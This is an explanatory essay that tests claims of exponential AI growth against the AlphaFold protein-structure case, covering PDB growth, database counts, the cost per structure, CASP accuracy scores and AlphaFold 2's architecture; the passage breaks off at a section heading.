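# Is AI capability growing exponentially? The general evidence and the AlphaFold case

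## The claim, and what exponential growth means

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period of time. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that its abilities grow this way, and they often cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Laboratories worked out between 100,000 and 200,000 of these shapes over about fifty years. In July 2022, a year after releasing the program, DeepMind published predictions for more than 200 million. That increase was enormous, but it doesn't by itself show exponential growth, and what is true of protein prediction may not be true of AI in general.

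The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil makes the fullest version of the argument in *How AI Supercharges Drug Research*, an excerpt from his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He writes that medicine made "plodding, linear progress" when it relied on laboratory experiments and on doctors handing down their expertise. Because computing hardware improves exponentially and AI runs on that hardware, he argues, health care will also improve exponentially as AI takes over more of the work. His main example is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind completed in 2020. By his account, biologists had more than 180,000 protein structures to work with before AlphaFold 2 and hundreds of millions afterwards, and he expected them to have billions before long.

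That last forecast has held up fairly well. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that the biomedical institute Biohub released an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures in May 2026. One biologist interviewed for the article cautioned that the predictions still need evaluating.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, makes a different comparison. In a lecture at Cambridge, Hassabis (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, called the 200 million predictions "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The sum behind the remark starts from a rule of thumb among biologists, that a doctoral student needs an entire PhD of four or five years to find one structure:

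200,000,000 structures × 5 years = 1,000,000,000 years

At four years per structure, the total is 800 million years. An anniversary article by Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, assumes "a year or more" per structure and arrives at hundreds of millions of years. These totals estimate the laboratory work needed to match the predictions. They are hypothetical, since by Hassabis's account almost none of the structures from less studied organisms would have become available otherwise. They also do not measure a growth rate, because each describes a single achievement. Later in the same lecture, Hassabis spoke of "exponential improvement", but he was discussing the safety of AI technologies in general and did not base the remark on the protein count.

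### What a protein structure is

A protein is a long chain of small molecules called amino acids, in an order that a gene specifies. In the body, the chain folds within milliseconds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape, described by the positions of the protein's atoms, is called its structure. The structure largely determines what the protein does, so people who study diseases or design drugs want to know it.

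Solving a structure means measuring it. Bever (2026) describes the classic method in *AlphaFold AI Program Reshapes Research*. Scientists get cells to make large quantities of one protein, purify it and crystallize it. They then pass X-rays through the crystal and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. Other laboratories use electron microscopes. Either way, one protein can take years of "finicky experiments", in the words of Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*. Researchers deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures of proteins and other large biological molecules.

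AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure by calculation, using the relationship between amino acid sequences and shapes that it learned from the PDB. Within seconds or minutes, it can produce atomic positions for a protein that nobody has ever crystallized. It also estimates its confidence in each part of the result. Hassabis called these estimates "very important for biologists" in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published. The predictions are stored in the AlphaFold Database, a public collection that Google DeepMind runs with EMBL-EBI, a European institute that hosts many of biology's largest databases.

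The before-and-after comparison therefore compares measured structures with calculated ones. Kurzweil, in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, does not mention this difference when he writes that scientists "determined the shapes" of 170,000 proteins in all of history until 2022, and that AlphaFold 2 then "discovered" over 200 million. The number of measured structures does not appear to have grown explosively. The PDB held around 140,000 structures in 2018 and roughly 240,000 by 2026, according to the essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*. Hassabis (2022), in *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe*, gave the figure as 190,000 in July 2022.

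### The shapes that growth can take

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. The PDB's growth has been close to linear, with about 50,000 new structures in roughly the four years before July 2022 and about 50,000 in the four years after. Kurzweil's description of laboratory work as linear is fair, at least for this period.

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period. If a quantity starts at h0 and doubles every d years, then after t years it has reached

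h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

The number d is the doubling time. After d years the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled; after 3d years it has grown eightfold. Growth is exponential if d stays constant, even if d is long. Savings that earn 2% a year, for example, grow exponentially with a doubling time of 35 years. In everyday speech "exponential" often just means "very fast", and much of the confusion about AlphaFold comes from mixing up the two meanings.

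The results of many doublings are hard to picture. Kurzweil illustrates this by comparing thirty steps of one, which make 30, with thirty doublings, which make about a billion. The essay *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* applies the same arithmetic to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, one of the measures researchers use for general AI. If that length doubles twice a year, it grows by a factor of 2^20, or about a million, in a decade. This factor is very sensitive to the doubling time, d. It falls to about 145,000 if d is seven months instead of six, and to about 1,000 if d is a year.

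To check whether growth is exponential, researchers usually plot it on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal additions. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiplications, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula gives

log2 h(t) = log2 h0 + t/d

The right-hand side is a constant plus a multiple of t, so plotting it against t gives a straight line with slope 1/d. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the doubling time has changed.

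A chart of this kind in Kurzweil's (2024) TED talk, *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, is much better evidence of exponential growth than the protein count. It shows that the number of calculations per second a constant dollar buys rose from 0.000007 in 1939 to half a trillion in 2024. Kurzweil puts the increase at 75 quadrillion-fold, which is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every eighteen months. The chart has many points, all in the same unit, and they lie near a straight line. But it measures computation per dollar, which is an input to AI, and doesn't show whether AI's abilities also grow at a steady rate.

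Other shapes are easy to mistake for an exponential. A logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling K:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here k sets how steep the curve is, and t0 is the time of the inflection point. At t0 the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Long before t0 the curve is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/k. Someone who has data only from that early stretch cannot tell from it that growth will level off.

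Growth is superexponential when its doubling time keeps getting shorter, so it curves upward on a logarithmic scale. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the formula reaches infinity after ten years. A real quantity might follow such a curve for a while, but it can't keep doing so.

A quantity can also take a one-off step, in which it jumps and then levels off or returns to its earlier pace. A single advance counts as a discontinuity when it equals many years of progress at the earlier rate.

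Two measurements are not enough to distinguish these shapes. Suppose a quantity is 10 in year 0 and 40 in year 2. Every row of the table below matches both values.

| Shape | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 15 more each year | 10 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Exponential: doubles every year | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Logistic: ceiling of 50 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 47 | 49 |
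| Superexponential: 10 × 2^(t²/2) | 10 | 14 | 40 | 226 | 2,560 |
| One-off step during year 2 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

By year 4 the forecasts range from 40 to 2,560. A third measurement helps but may not settle which forecast is right. For example, a value of 25 in year 1 would rule out the exponential forecast but fit the linear and logistic ones equally well.

The popular AlphaFold comparison is between 190,000 structures and 200 million. That increase takes about ten doublings, so if it happened within a year, the doubling time was about five weeks. At that pace there would have been about 200 billion structures by the middle of 2023 and 200 trillion a year later. Biohub's atlas, the work of a different program, held 1.1 billion in May 2026. Nobody who cites AlphaFold believes in a five-week doubling time, but an exponential drawn through the two numbers implies one. A step followed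 by much slower growth describes the count far better.

### Three meanings of progress

A growth curve also needs a label on its vertical axis, and people use the word "progress" for at least three different quantities.

One is output, meaning how much a system produces. The number of structures measures output, and it depends on how good the program is, but also on how many proteins its owners feed into it and how many computers they run it on. DeepMind reached 200 million structures by running a finished program on Google's computers for a year, so output can rise a great deal while the program stays the same.

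Another is accuracy on a task. For AlphaFold, this means how closely a predicted structure matches the one later measured in a laboratory, which the field's standard blind test, CASP, scores from 0 to 100. A quantity with a ceiling cannot grow exponentially for long. According to Hassabis, the best teams had been stuck at around 60 points on the hardest proteins for a decade before AlphaFold. A score of 60 cannot double on this scale, although the remaining error can halve repeatedly. The same improvements can therefore look like a levelling-off when measured by score and like steady exponential progress when measured by error, so a claim about the growth of accuracy means little without a stated measure.

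When people say that AI is growing exponentially, they usually mean its general capability, which is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says that general intelligence requires "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". AlphaFold has at most one of these capabilities. It was not designed to write a letter or plan a trip, and it cannot do either.

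Protein folding was also an unusually suitable problem. Hassabis looks for problems with an immense space of possible answers, a clear objective to optimize, and plenty of data or a good simulator to learn from. Protein folding has the first two, and decades of deposits in the PDB supplied just about enough data. Plenty of useful work is different, because often nobody can state the objective precisely and no archive of correct answers exists. A problem like protein folding can also be finished. By August 2026 Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team, and Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, notes that the system had largely done the job it was made for.

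Kurzweil argues that cheaper computation leads to more protein structures, which in turn lead to better medicine. His argument works only if every step is true. Cheaper computation can increase the number of predictions without improving them. A program can also become extremely accurate at one task while AI makes no progress on other tasks, or improves rapidly at them for unrelated reasons.

Anyone who bases a claim about the growth of AI on AlphaFold therefore needs to explain why the number of structures rose so suddenly and whether that could happen again. They also need to establish whether accuracy improved over the same years, whether any improvement was gradual or came in jumps, and how far biologists can rely on a predicted structure when there is no solved one. Even if the answers are all favorable, there is still the question of how much we can infer about the growth rate of a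 whole technology from one program for one problem. The broader claim needs evidence from general AI systems: a scale for comparing them, enough measurements to distinguish an exponential from similar curves, some reason to expect the growth to continue, and signs that systems with higher scores also do better at real work.

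## Where the 200 million structures came from

Accounts of AlphaFold usually start with the number of protein structures that laboratories had already solved, but the numbers differ. The paper that described the program, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), gives "around 100,000 unique proteins". *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), an economic study of AlphaFold's effects, gives roughly 130,000. Hassabis used about 170,000 in his Nobel lecture. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, 2021) gives just over 180,000 structures, but only some 55,000 distinct proteins.

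The larger figures count entries in the PDB. Laboratories often solve the same protein more than once, for example with a different drug molecule attached, and each result gets its own entry. Some entries contain DNA or RNA but no protein. The smaller figures count each protein once, which requires a rule for when a shortened or mutated version counts as a different protein. Different rules probably explain why two papers published four months apart gave figures of 100,000 and 55,000.

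The choice of starting figure hardly matters for the argument about growth, because reaching 200 million takes about twelve doublings from 55,000 and about ten from 190,000. How fast the experimental count was growing on its own matters more, because an exponential trend in laboratory work would make the AlphaFold figure look like the next point on an existing curve.

### Growth in the laboratory

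The table uses yearly totals from *PDB Statistics*, published by RCSB PDB, the American organization that helps run the archive. The totals cover every year since 1976, when the archive held 13 structures. The average doubling time over a period is its length divided by the number of doublings. From 1990 to 2000, for example, the archive grew by a factor of 26.8, which is 4.74 doublings, so each took an average of 10 / 4.74 = 2.1 years.

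| End of year | Structures in the PDB | Added that year | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 507 | 142 | |
| 2000 | 13,583 | 2,624 | 2.1 years |
| 2010 | 69,486 | 7,742 | 4.2 years |
| 2020 | 172,815 | 14,006 | 7.6 years |
| 2025 | 245,392 | 15,730 | 9.9 years |

The doubling time in the last column has lengthened almost fivefold, whereas under exponential growth it would have stayed constant. Laboratories have kept increasing their output, but by a shrinking percentage. They added only 12% more structures in 2025 than in 2020. Over the whole period, the archive's growth has been between linear and exponential.

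The archive's growth in the 1990s shows the risk of extrapolating from a past trend. The archive grew very rapidly that decade, and its size was measured in the same unit every year. Yet extending the decade's average growth rate to the end of 2025 gives about 50 million structures, roughly 200 times the real number. Growth was already slowing during the 1990s, with a doubling time of 1.7 years in the first half of the decade and 2.7 years in the second.

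Published growth rates can also go out of date. RCSB PDB's *PDB Reaches a New Milestone* (2026) reports that the archive has passed 250,000 entries and describes it as doubling every six to eight years. That was true in the 2010s, but the archive held half its present number of entries at the end of 2016, so the latest doubling took a little over nine years.

AlphaFold has not visibly changed this curve. Hill and Stein found that laboratories have solved structures at almost the same rate since 2021. Experimenters use the predictions mainly as starting models when they interpret their own data. The 200 million predictions came from a different process, with its own inputs and limit, so they don't continue the laboratory trend.

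### One structure every ten seconds

Hassabis explained how the number came about in an interview for Cleo Abram's series *Huge Conversations*. In 2021 his team was discussing how to give biologists access to AlphaFold. The custom in the field, for more than forty years, had been to set up a server. A scientist would send in a sequence, and the server would send back a predicted structure, perhaps a few days later because most prediction programs were slow. AlphaFold was fast enough to make another plan possible. During the meeting Hassabis worked out on his phone how long it would take to predict the structure of every protein known to science. There were about 200 million, and he assumed one every ten seconds:

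200,000,000 proteins × 10 seconds = 2,000,000,000 seconds ≈ 63 years

At that speed, the job would take one machine 63 years, or 63 machines one year. Hassabis concluded that it "would be possible in a year" and would probably take less effort than building the server.

Jumper and colleagues published slower timings. On one graphics processor of a type then common in data centers, AlphaFold needed 0.6 minutes for a protein of 256 amino acids and 1.1 minutes for one of 384. At those speeds, 200 million proteins would take 230 to 420 processor-years, plus time on ordinary processors to search for related sequences. Even so, a few hundred graphics processors, a modest number for a company of Google's size, could finish in a year.

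DeepMind also reduced the computation needed. AlphaFold consists of five separately trained models, and normally all five make a prediction and the user keeps the most confident one. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the 200 million entries come from a single model. For most of the collection, DeepMind left out proteins longer than 1,280 amino acids, which take much longer to predict. One of 2,500 amino acids took over two hours, about 200 times as long as one of 256.

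The number of predictions therefore depends on the supply of known amino acid sequences, computing capacity, and somebody's decision to run the program on everything instead of waiting for requests. Computing capacity is the number of machines multiplied by how many predictions each can make in the time available. The maximum number of predictions is set by either this capacity or the number of known sequences, whichever is smaller.

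Each of the three has a different history. The sequences accumulated gradually. Biologists usually read a protein's sequence from its gene, and reading DNA has become far cheaper since the first human genome. By 2021 UniProt, the main public catalog of proteins, listed almost 220 million sequences, but Varadi and colleagues could find experimental structures for only about one in 4,000 of them. Computing time per structure fell abruptly when a fast program became accurate enough to be worth running on that many sequences, and the decision to run it took one meeting.

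Decades of DNA sequencing had identified many proteins with no known structure, and DeepMind predicted structures for most of them in one go. How quickly the count rose depended on how many machines the company used. If it had used 630 machines instead of 63, the work would have taken about five weeks instead of a year by Hassabis's calculation, and the growth rate would have looked ten times as high.

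### What the count did next

The AlphaFold Database lets us count predictions over time separately from experimental structures. It opened in July 2021 with more than 360,000 predictions, covering nearly all human proteins and those of 20 other organisms, including the mouse, fruit fly and maize. In December 2021 and January 2022, DeepMind and EMBL-EBI added the expert-reviewed part of UniProt and the proteins of organisms important to global health. They added most of the remaining sequences in July 2022. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* give exact totals for the full collection and for its expansion in October 2025.

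| Date | Predicted structures | Average doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | over 360,000 | |
| January 2022 | nearly 1 million | about 4 months |
| July 2022 | 214.7 million | about 3 weeks |
| October 2025 | 241.1 million | about 19 years |

No exponential curve passes through these points. Within the first year, the doubling time fell from four months to three weeks, and then it became longer than the PDB's. The PDB's collection of laboratory-determined structures grew by 23% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, while the AlphaFold Database grew by 12% from July 2022 to October 2025.

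An exponential fitted to the first year alone has nearly the same doubling time as one fitted to the popular comparison between measured and predicted structures. Going from 360,000 to 214.7 million structures takes a little over nine doublings, or one every five to six weeks. Continuing at that pace until October 2025 would add about 30 more doublings and bring the total to about 100 to 400 quadrillion (1 to 4 × 10^17), depending on how one rounds the dates and whether one starts from 360,000 or the 300,000 that some accounts use. The actual total was 241 million, so the forecast was too high by a factor of at least several hundred million.

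Nobody had enough protein sequences to produce that many structures. UniParc, a much larger archive in which UniProt keeps nearly every protein sequence ever made public, held about 1.05 billion in January 2026. The forecast is about a hundred million times that number.

The people running the project never expected exponential growth. In *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands*, which announced the opening of the database, Hassabis said it would expand to over 100 million structures in the coming months. Varadi and colleagues planned to release over a million structures first, then more than 100 million in 2022. They could say roughly how large the database would become because they knew how many proteins were on their list. It had about 130 million sequences, each representing a group of very similar ones. DeepMind eventually ran the program on most of UniProt, a longer list,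 and this change added more than 80 million structures.

Since then, the database has been updated to reflect changes in UniProt. The October 2025 update added 65.7 million predictions for proteins that had entered UniProt and removed 39.3 million whose records UniProt had withdrawn. The other 175 million kept the atomic positions AlphaFold had calculated for the previous version, except for a small number whose sequences had changed. In November 2022, DeepMind replaced about 4% of the predictions, more than eight million, because a numerical bug had made them inaccurate. This made the database considerably better without changing the total number of predictions.

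The count could even fall. UniProt (2025) announced that it would remove up to 43% of the proteins in its main catalog to concentrate on reference proteomes, which are complete sets of proteins from organisms selected to represent their groups. The first release of 2026 contained 203 million entries (UniProt, 2026), fewer than the 241 million predictions already in the AlphaFold Database. If EMBL-EBI keeps removing predictions when UniProt removes the sequences, a future update may shrink the database, but that would not mean AI had become worse at predicting protein structures.

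### From millions to billions

Catalogs other than UniProt list proteins found through metagenomics. In this method, scientists collect DNA from soil, seawater or the human gut and sequence all of it together, without first isolating the organisms. It has turned up billions of proteins, mostly from microbes nobody has grown in a laboratory. AlphaFold's developers left these catalogs out of the database.

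In November 2022, four months after DeepMind reached 200 million, Meta AI released the ESM Metagenomic Atlas with more than 600 million predictions. Its researchers used another program, ESMFold, which predicts a structure from a single sequence and so skips the search for related proteins that AlphaFold relies on. They reported that this made prediction up to 60 times faster. ESMFold was fast enough to cover nearly all of MGnify90, a public metagenomic catalog, so the size of that catalog determined the number of predictions, as it had with AlphaFold.

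Biohub (2026) released the successor to that atlas, mentioned earlier, in May 2026 with 1.1 billion predictions. It has over 800 million more entries than the AlphaFold Database, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, and most of them come from metagenomic sequences. The increase from just over 600 million to 1.1 billion took three and a half years, a doubling time of about four years. At AlphaFold's first-year growth rate, the same increase would have taken less than five weeks.

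Kurzweil's forecast of billions of structures has not quite come true, since the largest collection has passed one billion but not two. Reaching several billion looks feasible, though. Biohub's *ESM Atlas* lists 6.8 billion different sequences, drawn from UniProt, MGnify and other public sources, and Biohub has so far predicted structures for only about a sixth of them. The supply of sequences was not the immediate limit here, and with enough computing time someone could predict structures for the rest.

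But a factor of six is fewer than three doublings. After that, growth would depend on how fast biologists find new sequences, or on how similar two sequences must be for a catalog to count them as one. Kurzweil's forecast can come true without exponential growth, because a few large batches are enough to get from millions to billions.

Another way to increase the number is to change what counts as a structure. Proteins often work in complexes of two or more bound together, and a program can predict the shape of the whole complex. In March 2026 EMBL-EBI and its partners began adding such predictions to the AlphaFold Database. Instruct-ERIC's *Millions of AI-Predicted Structures Added to AlphaFold Database* (2026) describes this as a step toward doubling the database's size. *AlphaFold Database now includes millions of protein complex structures* (2026) reports that the partners had calculated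 30 million complexes and added 1.7 million that met their standard for high confidence.

These were all pairs of identical proteins. Including pairs of different proteins would make the possible total far larger. The roughly 20,000 human proteins alone can form about 200 million different pairs, although most of those pairs never bind in a cell. Predicting a structure for every pair could match AlphaFold's 200 million using the proteins of a single species. Whether the database grows by 1.7 million or by hundreds of millions therefore depends partly on which results its managers consider worth publishing.

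### The cost of a structure

The cost of each structure is a better argument for AlphaFold's importance than the total number. Solving one structure in the laboratory takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein. AlphaFold predicts one in about a minute on one graphics processor. If the processor rents for three dollars an hour, the prediction costs five cents, or about two million times less. When Hassabis announced the 200 million structures, he quoted the cardiologist Eric Topol as saying that the time needed had fallen from months or years to seconds.

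This argument avoids most of the difficulties with the count, because the cost of one prediction does not depend on how many proteins UniProt lists or on whether DeepMind decides to process them all. The drop in cost is also what changed for biologists. Hassabis told Abram that people who study crops or neglected tropical diseases, and who often lack the money to determine structures themselves, can now go straight to the questions that interest them. A two-million-fold reduction in cost is a huge advance, as long as the predicted structure can replace a measured one.

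A fall of that size amounts to about 21 halvings. If the time needed per structure had declined exponentially, those halvings would have come at regular intervals, and a structure would have taken a few months of work in one period, a week in another, and later a day and then an hour. Instead, for proteins unlike any in the PDB, laboratory work remained the only dependable method until 2020, when an alternative appeared that took minutes. The time fell because biologists could switch to a different method, and they can make that switch only once. The older method didn't become two million times faster, and anyone who needs a measured structure still has to do the experiment.

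This was an extreme discontinuity in the sense defined earlier. At the 2022 rate of about 14,300 new structures a year, laboratories would need about 14,000 years to produce 200 million. This comparison overstates the jump because a prediction is not equal to an experiment, but the conclusion would hold even if only one prediction in a hundred were good enough to count.

The computing cost has continued to fall. After AlphaFold's success in the 2020 round of CASP, Jumper and colleagues found that they could leave out a step that repeated much of the calculation. This made the program eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. Meta AI's faster method followed in 2022, and Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports a further speedup of about ten times for Biohub's newest program when it works from a single sequence. Hardware is also getting cheaper, and Kurzweil's exponential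 trend in computation per dollar does apply here. It's quite possible that the cost of calculating a structure will decline more or less exponentially for some years.

That decline matters much less to biologists than the original drop. Replacing a year of laboratory work with a minute of computation saves almost a year, while cutting that minute to a second saves only 59 seconds. Anyone who just needs a structure from the AlphaFold Database can already look it up for free. Further savings mainly help people who want to run billions of predictions or test huge numbers of possible drug molecules.

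Computers had been predicting protein structures for decades before 2020, in days rather than years and at a small fraction of the cost of an experiment. Most of those structures were too inaccurate to replace laboratory work, except where the PDB already held a close relative of the protein. The cost of a usable structure fell suddenly because fast predictions became accurate enough to use.

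## How structure prediction became accurate

A program's accuracy is better evidence of its ability than the number of structures it has predicted, and protein structure prediction has an unusually long and fair record of accuracy. Researchers have tested their programs against one another every two years since 1994 in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction.

### The blind test and its score

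Laboratories that are about to finish measuring a protein's structure give CASP's organizers its amino acid sequence but keep the structure confidential. Competing teams receive the sequence and submit the structures their programs predict. When the measurements are ready, independent assessors compare them with the predictions. Assessors may not compete in the categories they judge (CASP, 2026). *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions in 2024.

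Blind testing matters because developers who already know the answers can fool themselves by tuning a program to familiar proteins or reporting mostly its successes. *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023) mentions claims from Johns Hopkins in the 1990s that researchers there had largely solved structure prediction, more than twenty years before AlphaFold 2.

The targets vary greatly in difficulty. If the PDB holds a close relative of a protein, a team can use the relative's structure as a template. The hardest category, free modeling, consists of proteins with no recognizable relative in the PDB, so a program has no template to work from.

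CASP's main score is GDT, short for Global Distance Test. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and look at one carbon atom in the backbone of each amino acid. They work out what percentage of these atoms lie within 1 ångström of their measured positions, moving the prediction around to get the highest percentage they can. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, about the width of an atom.) They do the same for distances of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and average the four results:

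GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose a prediction places 60% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8. Its score is the average of these percentages, 82. A stricter version of the test uses distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If 30% of the atoms are within 0.5 ångströms, the same prediction scores 65.

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who has competed in CASP, explains what the standard scores mean. Random predictions score about 20, and a score of about 50 means the protein's overall shape is roughly right. At 70 the shape is accurate, and scores rise above 90 only when the small details are correct too.

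### Scores from 1994 to 2020

In the first round, the best team's median score over all targets was 47. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* reports that the score rose to about 60 by 2002 and stayed there for many years. Hassabis's figure of 60 for the decade before AlphaFold fits this overall score better than the score for the hardest proteins, on which teams did considerably worse.

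Our World in Data's *Protein folding prediction accuracy* charts the best team's median score in free modeling from 2006 to 2020. The table combines Nielsen's range for the stagnant years with the later scores in AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020). Its last column divides each score by 100 minus that score.

| CASP round | Best team's median on the hardest targets | Score ÷ missing points |
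|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2014 | mostly 30 to 50, with no lasting rise | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| 2016 | about 40 | 0.7 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | just under 60 | 1.4 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87.0 | 6.7 |

If the scores followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, the ratio in the last column would grow by the same factor in every round. Instead, it showed no lasting growth for a decade, then doubled in 2018 and rose more than fourfold in 2020. The scores later leveled off, as they would on a logistic curve, but no single logistic curve with that ceiling fits the whole series, and an exponential fits even worse.

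Progress had resumed before DeepMind entered the field. University groups had been trying for decades to predict which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein, and for many years only about a fifth of their predicted contacts were correct. According to CASP's history of its results, the best program's precision was 27% in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. The predicted structures also improved over this period. For proteins with a template in the PDB, accuracy increased more between 2014 and 2016 than in the previous ten years.

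In 2018 the first AlphaFold won the free modeling category by a clear margin, though it had the best prediction for only about a third of all targets. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. Its median score over all targets was 92.4, and its typical error in backbone atom positions was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best program.

AlQuraishi checked whether easy targets or a median that hid poor predictions could explain the result. The organizers had found the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds. Of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions, only five scored below 70. Two of these were for structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method often used on floppy proteins with no single well-defined shape. The other three proteins were parts of larger complexes, and AlphaFold 2 had to predict them without their partners.

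### Reaching the ceiling

AlphaFold 2 scored about 87 out of 100 on the hardest targets, about 28 points more than its predecessor had two years earlier. Another gain of that size is impossible because it would exceed the scale's maximum. The practical limit is below 100 because the measured structures contain errors. The organizers of the CASP prediction contest consider a score above 90 competitive with experiment, and AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets.

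The remaining error cannot keep halving either, at least as CASP measures it. Assessors calculate the distance between a prediction and an experimental result, so if the experiment is slightly wrong, even a perfect prediction loses points. Once the remaining error is about as small as the experimental error, the score no longer measures how good the program is.

Accuracy for single proteins seems to have plateaued. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the best scores rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. They attribute the plateau mainly to experimental uncertainty, and their evidence supports this. Programs produced fewer poor predictions in 2024, but the top scores barely changed. Most proteins whose best prediction scored below 90 were large, with at least 500 amino acids. *CASP16 protein monomer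 structure prediction assessment* (2025) reports that at least one team predicted the overall fold correctly for every target.

The line is flat after 2020 because one test had become too easy and researchers moved on to harder problems, so it doesn't show that AI had stopped improving at structural biology.

Complexes of several proteins were the first of these. Assessors check which amino acids touch across the boundary between two chains. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of predicted contacts that are real with the share of real contacts that the program found. It almost doubled between 2020 and 2022, after researchers adapted AlphaFold's methods to complexes. Nature's *After AlphaFold* quotes the computational biologist Yang Zhang as saying in 2022 that "everyone is using AlphaFold." By 2024 the average score was around 0.8. Some of the latest gain may have come from easier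 targets, and there was probably still room to improve.

Other problems have proved more stubborn:

- **Antibodies.** An antibody and the protein it attaches to have usually not evolved together, so their sequences contain few clues about where they touch. In 2024 even the best predictions were poor for three of eight such targets.
- **RNA.** Programs based on deep learning, the use of large neural networks, did no better in 2024 than older methods, and both did badly on molecules without a known relative. The PDB holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures to learn from.
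- **Drug-like molecules.** AI programs predicted how these bind to proteins much better than traditional software, but often less accurately than an experiment.
- **Motion.** Many proteins switch between several shapes. Without a template, programs usually predicted the alternative shapes poorly.

These results follow different curves for different kinds of structure. Between 2020 and 2024, accuracy leveled off for single proteins and rose sharply for complexes, while deep learning had yet to bring a comparable advance for RNA.

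For the 2026 round, the organizers looked for targets that are hard to predict with current programs. When CASP asked laboratories for targets, it advised that a structure AlphaFold 3 can predict well is probably not challenging enough. Harder targets make the test more useful to developers, but the 2026 scores won't be directly comparable with those from earlier rounds. If the average score falls in 2026, the harder targets may be the reason.

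The organizers presented the results in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their structures. However, a first-place ranking doesn't measure how much accuracy has improved since 2024.

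### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts with a protein's amino acid sequence and searches large databases for similar sequences, many of them versions of the same protein in other species. It lines them up in a table called an alignment, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain. It can also use a few known structures of related proteins as templates.

The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 85 are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the one at position 20 bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the one at position 85 becomes smaller. Over millions of years, the versions that survive tend to have matching changes at both positions. Biologists call this co-evolution, and a program that detects it can infer that the two positions are probably close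 together in the folded protein.

AlphaFold 2 also builds a map with a cell for every pair of positions. For a protein of 256 amino acids, the map has 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers that represents what the program has calculated so far about how the two amino acids are placed relative to each other.

The alignment and the map then pass through the 48 blocks of a neural network called the Evoformer. Its layers use attention, a technique for calculating how much each piece of information should influence the update of another. Each block updates the map using patterns in the alignment, and uses the map to adjust which parts of the alignment get the most weight. The network can therefore use an early guess that two regions touch to find evidence in the sequences for or against it.

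The network also compares cells of the map with one another, three positions at a time. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart. These comparisons help make the map consistent with a real three-dimensional object.

Another part of the network then converts the map into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece and starts with all the pieces at the same point. It moves and rotates them into position in eight steps, and calculates the angles of the side chains that stick out from the backbone.

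Finally, the program feeds its results back into the Evoformer and repeats the process, normally three times. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a technical guide, explains that this lets the program refine its predictions.

Earlier programs, including the first AlphaFold, worked in separate stages. They condensed the alignment into statistics about pairs of positions, used a neural network to predict contacts or distances from those statistics, and passed the result to other software that searched for a matching shape. AlphaFold 2 uses a single network for all the stages from alignment to coordinates, so DeepMind could train them together to make the final structure more accurate.

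### What it learned from

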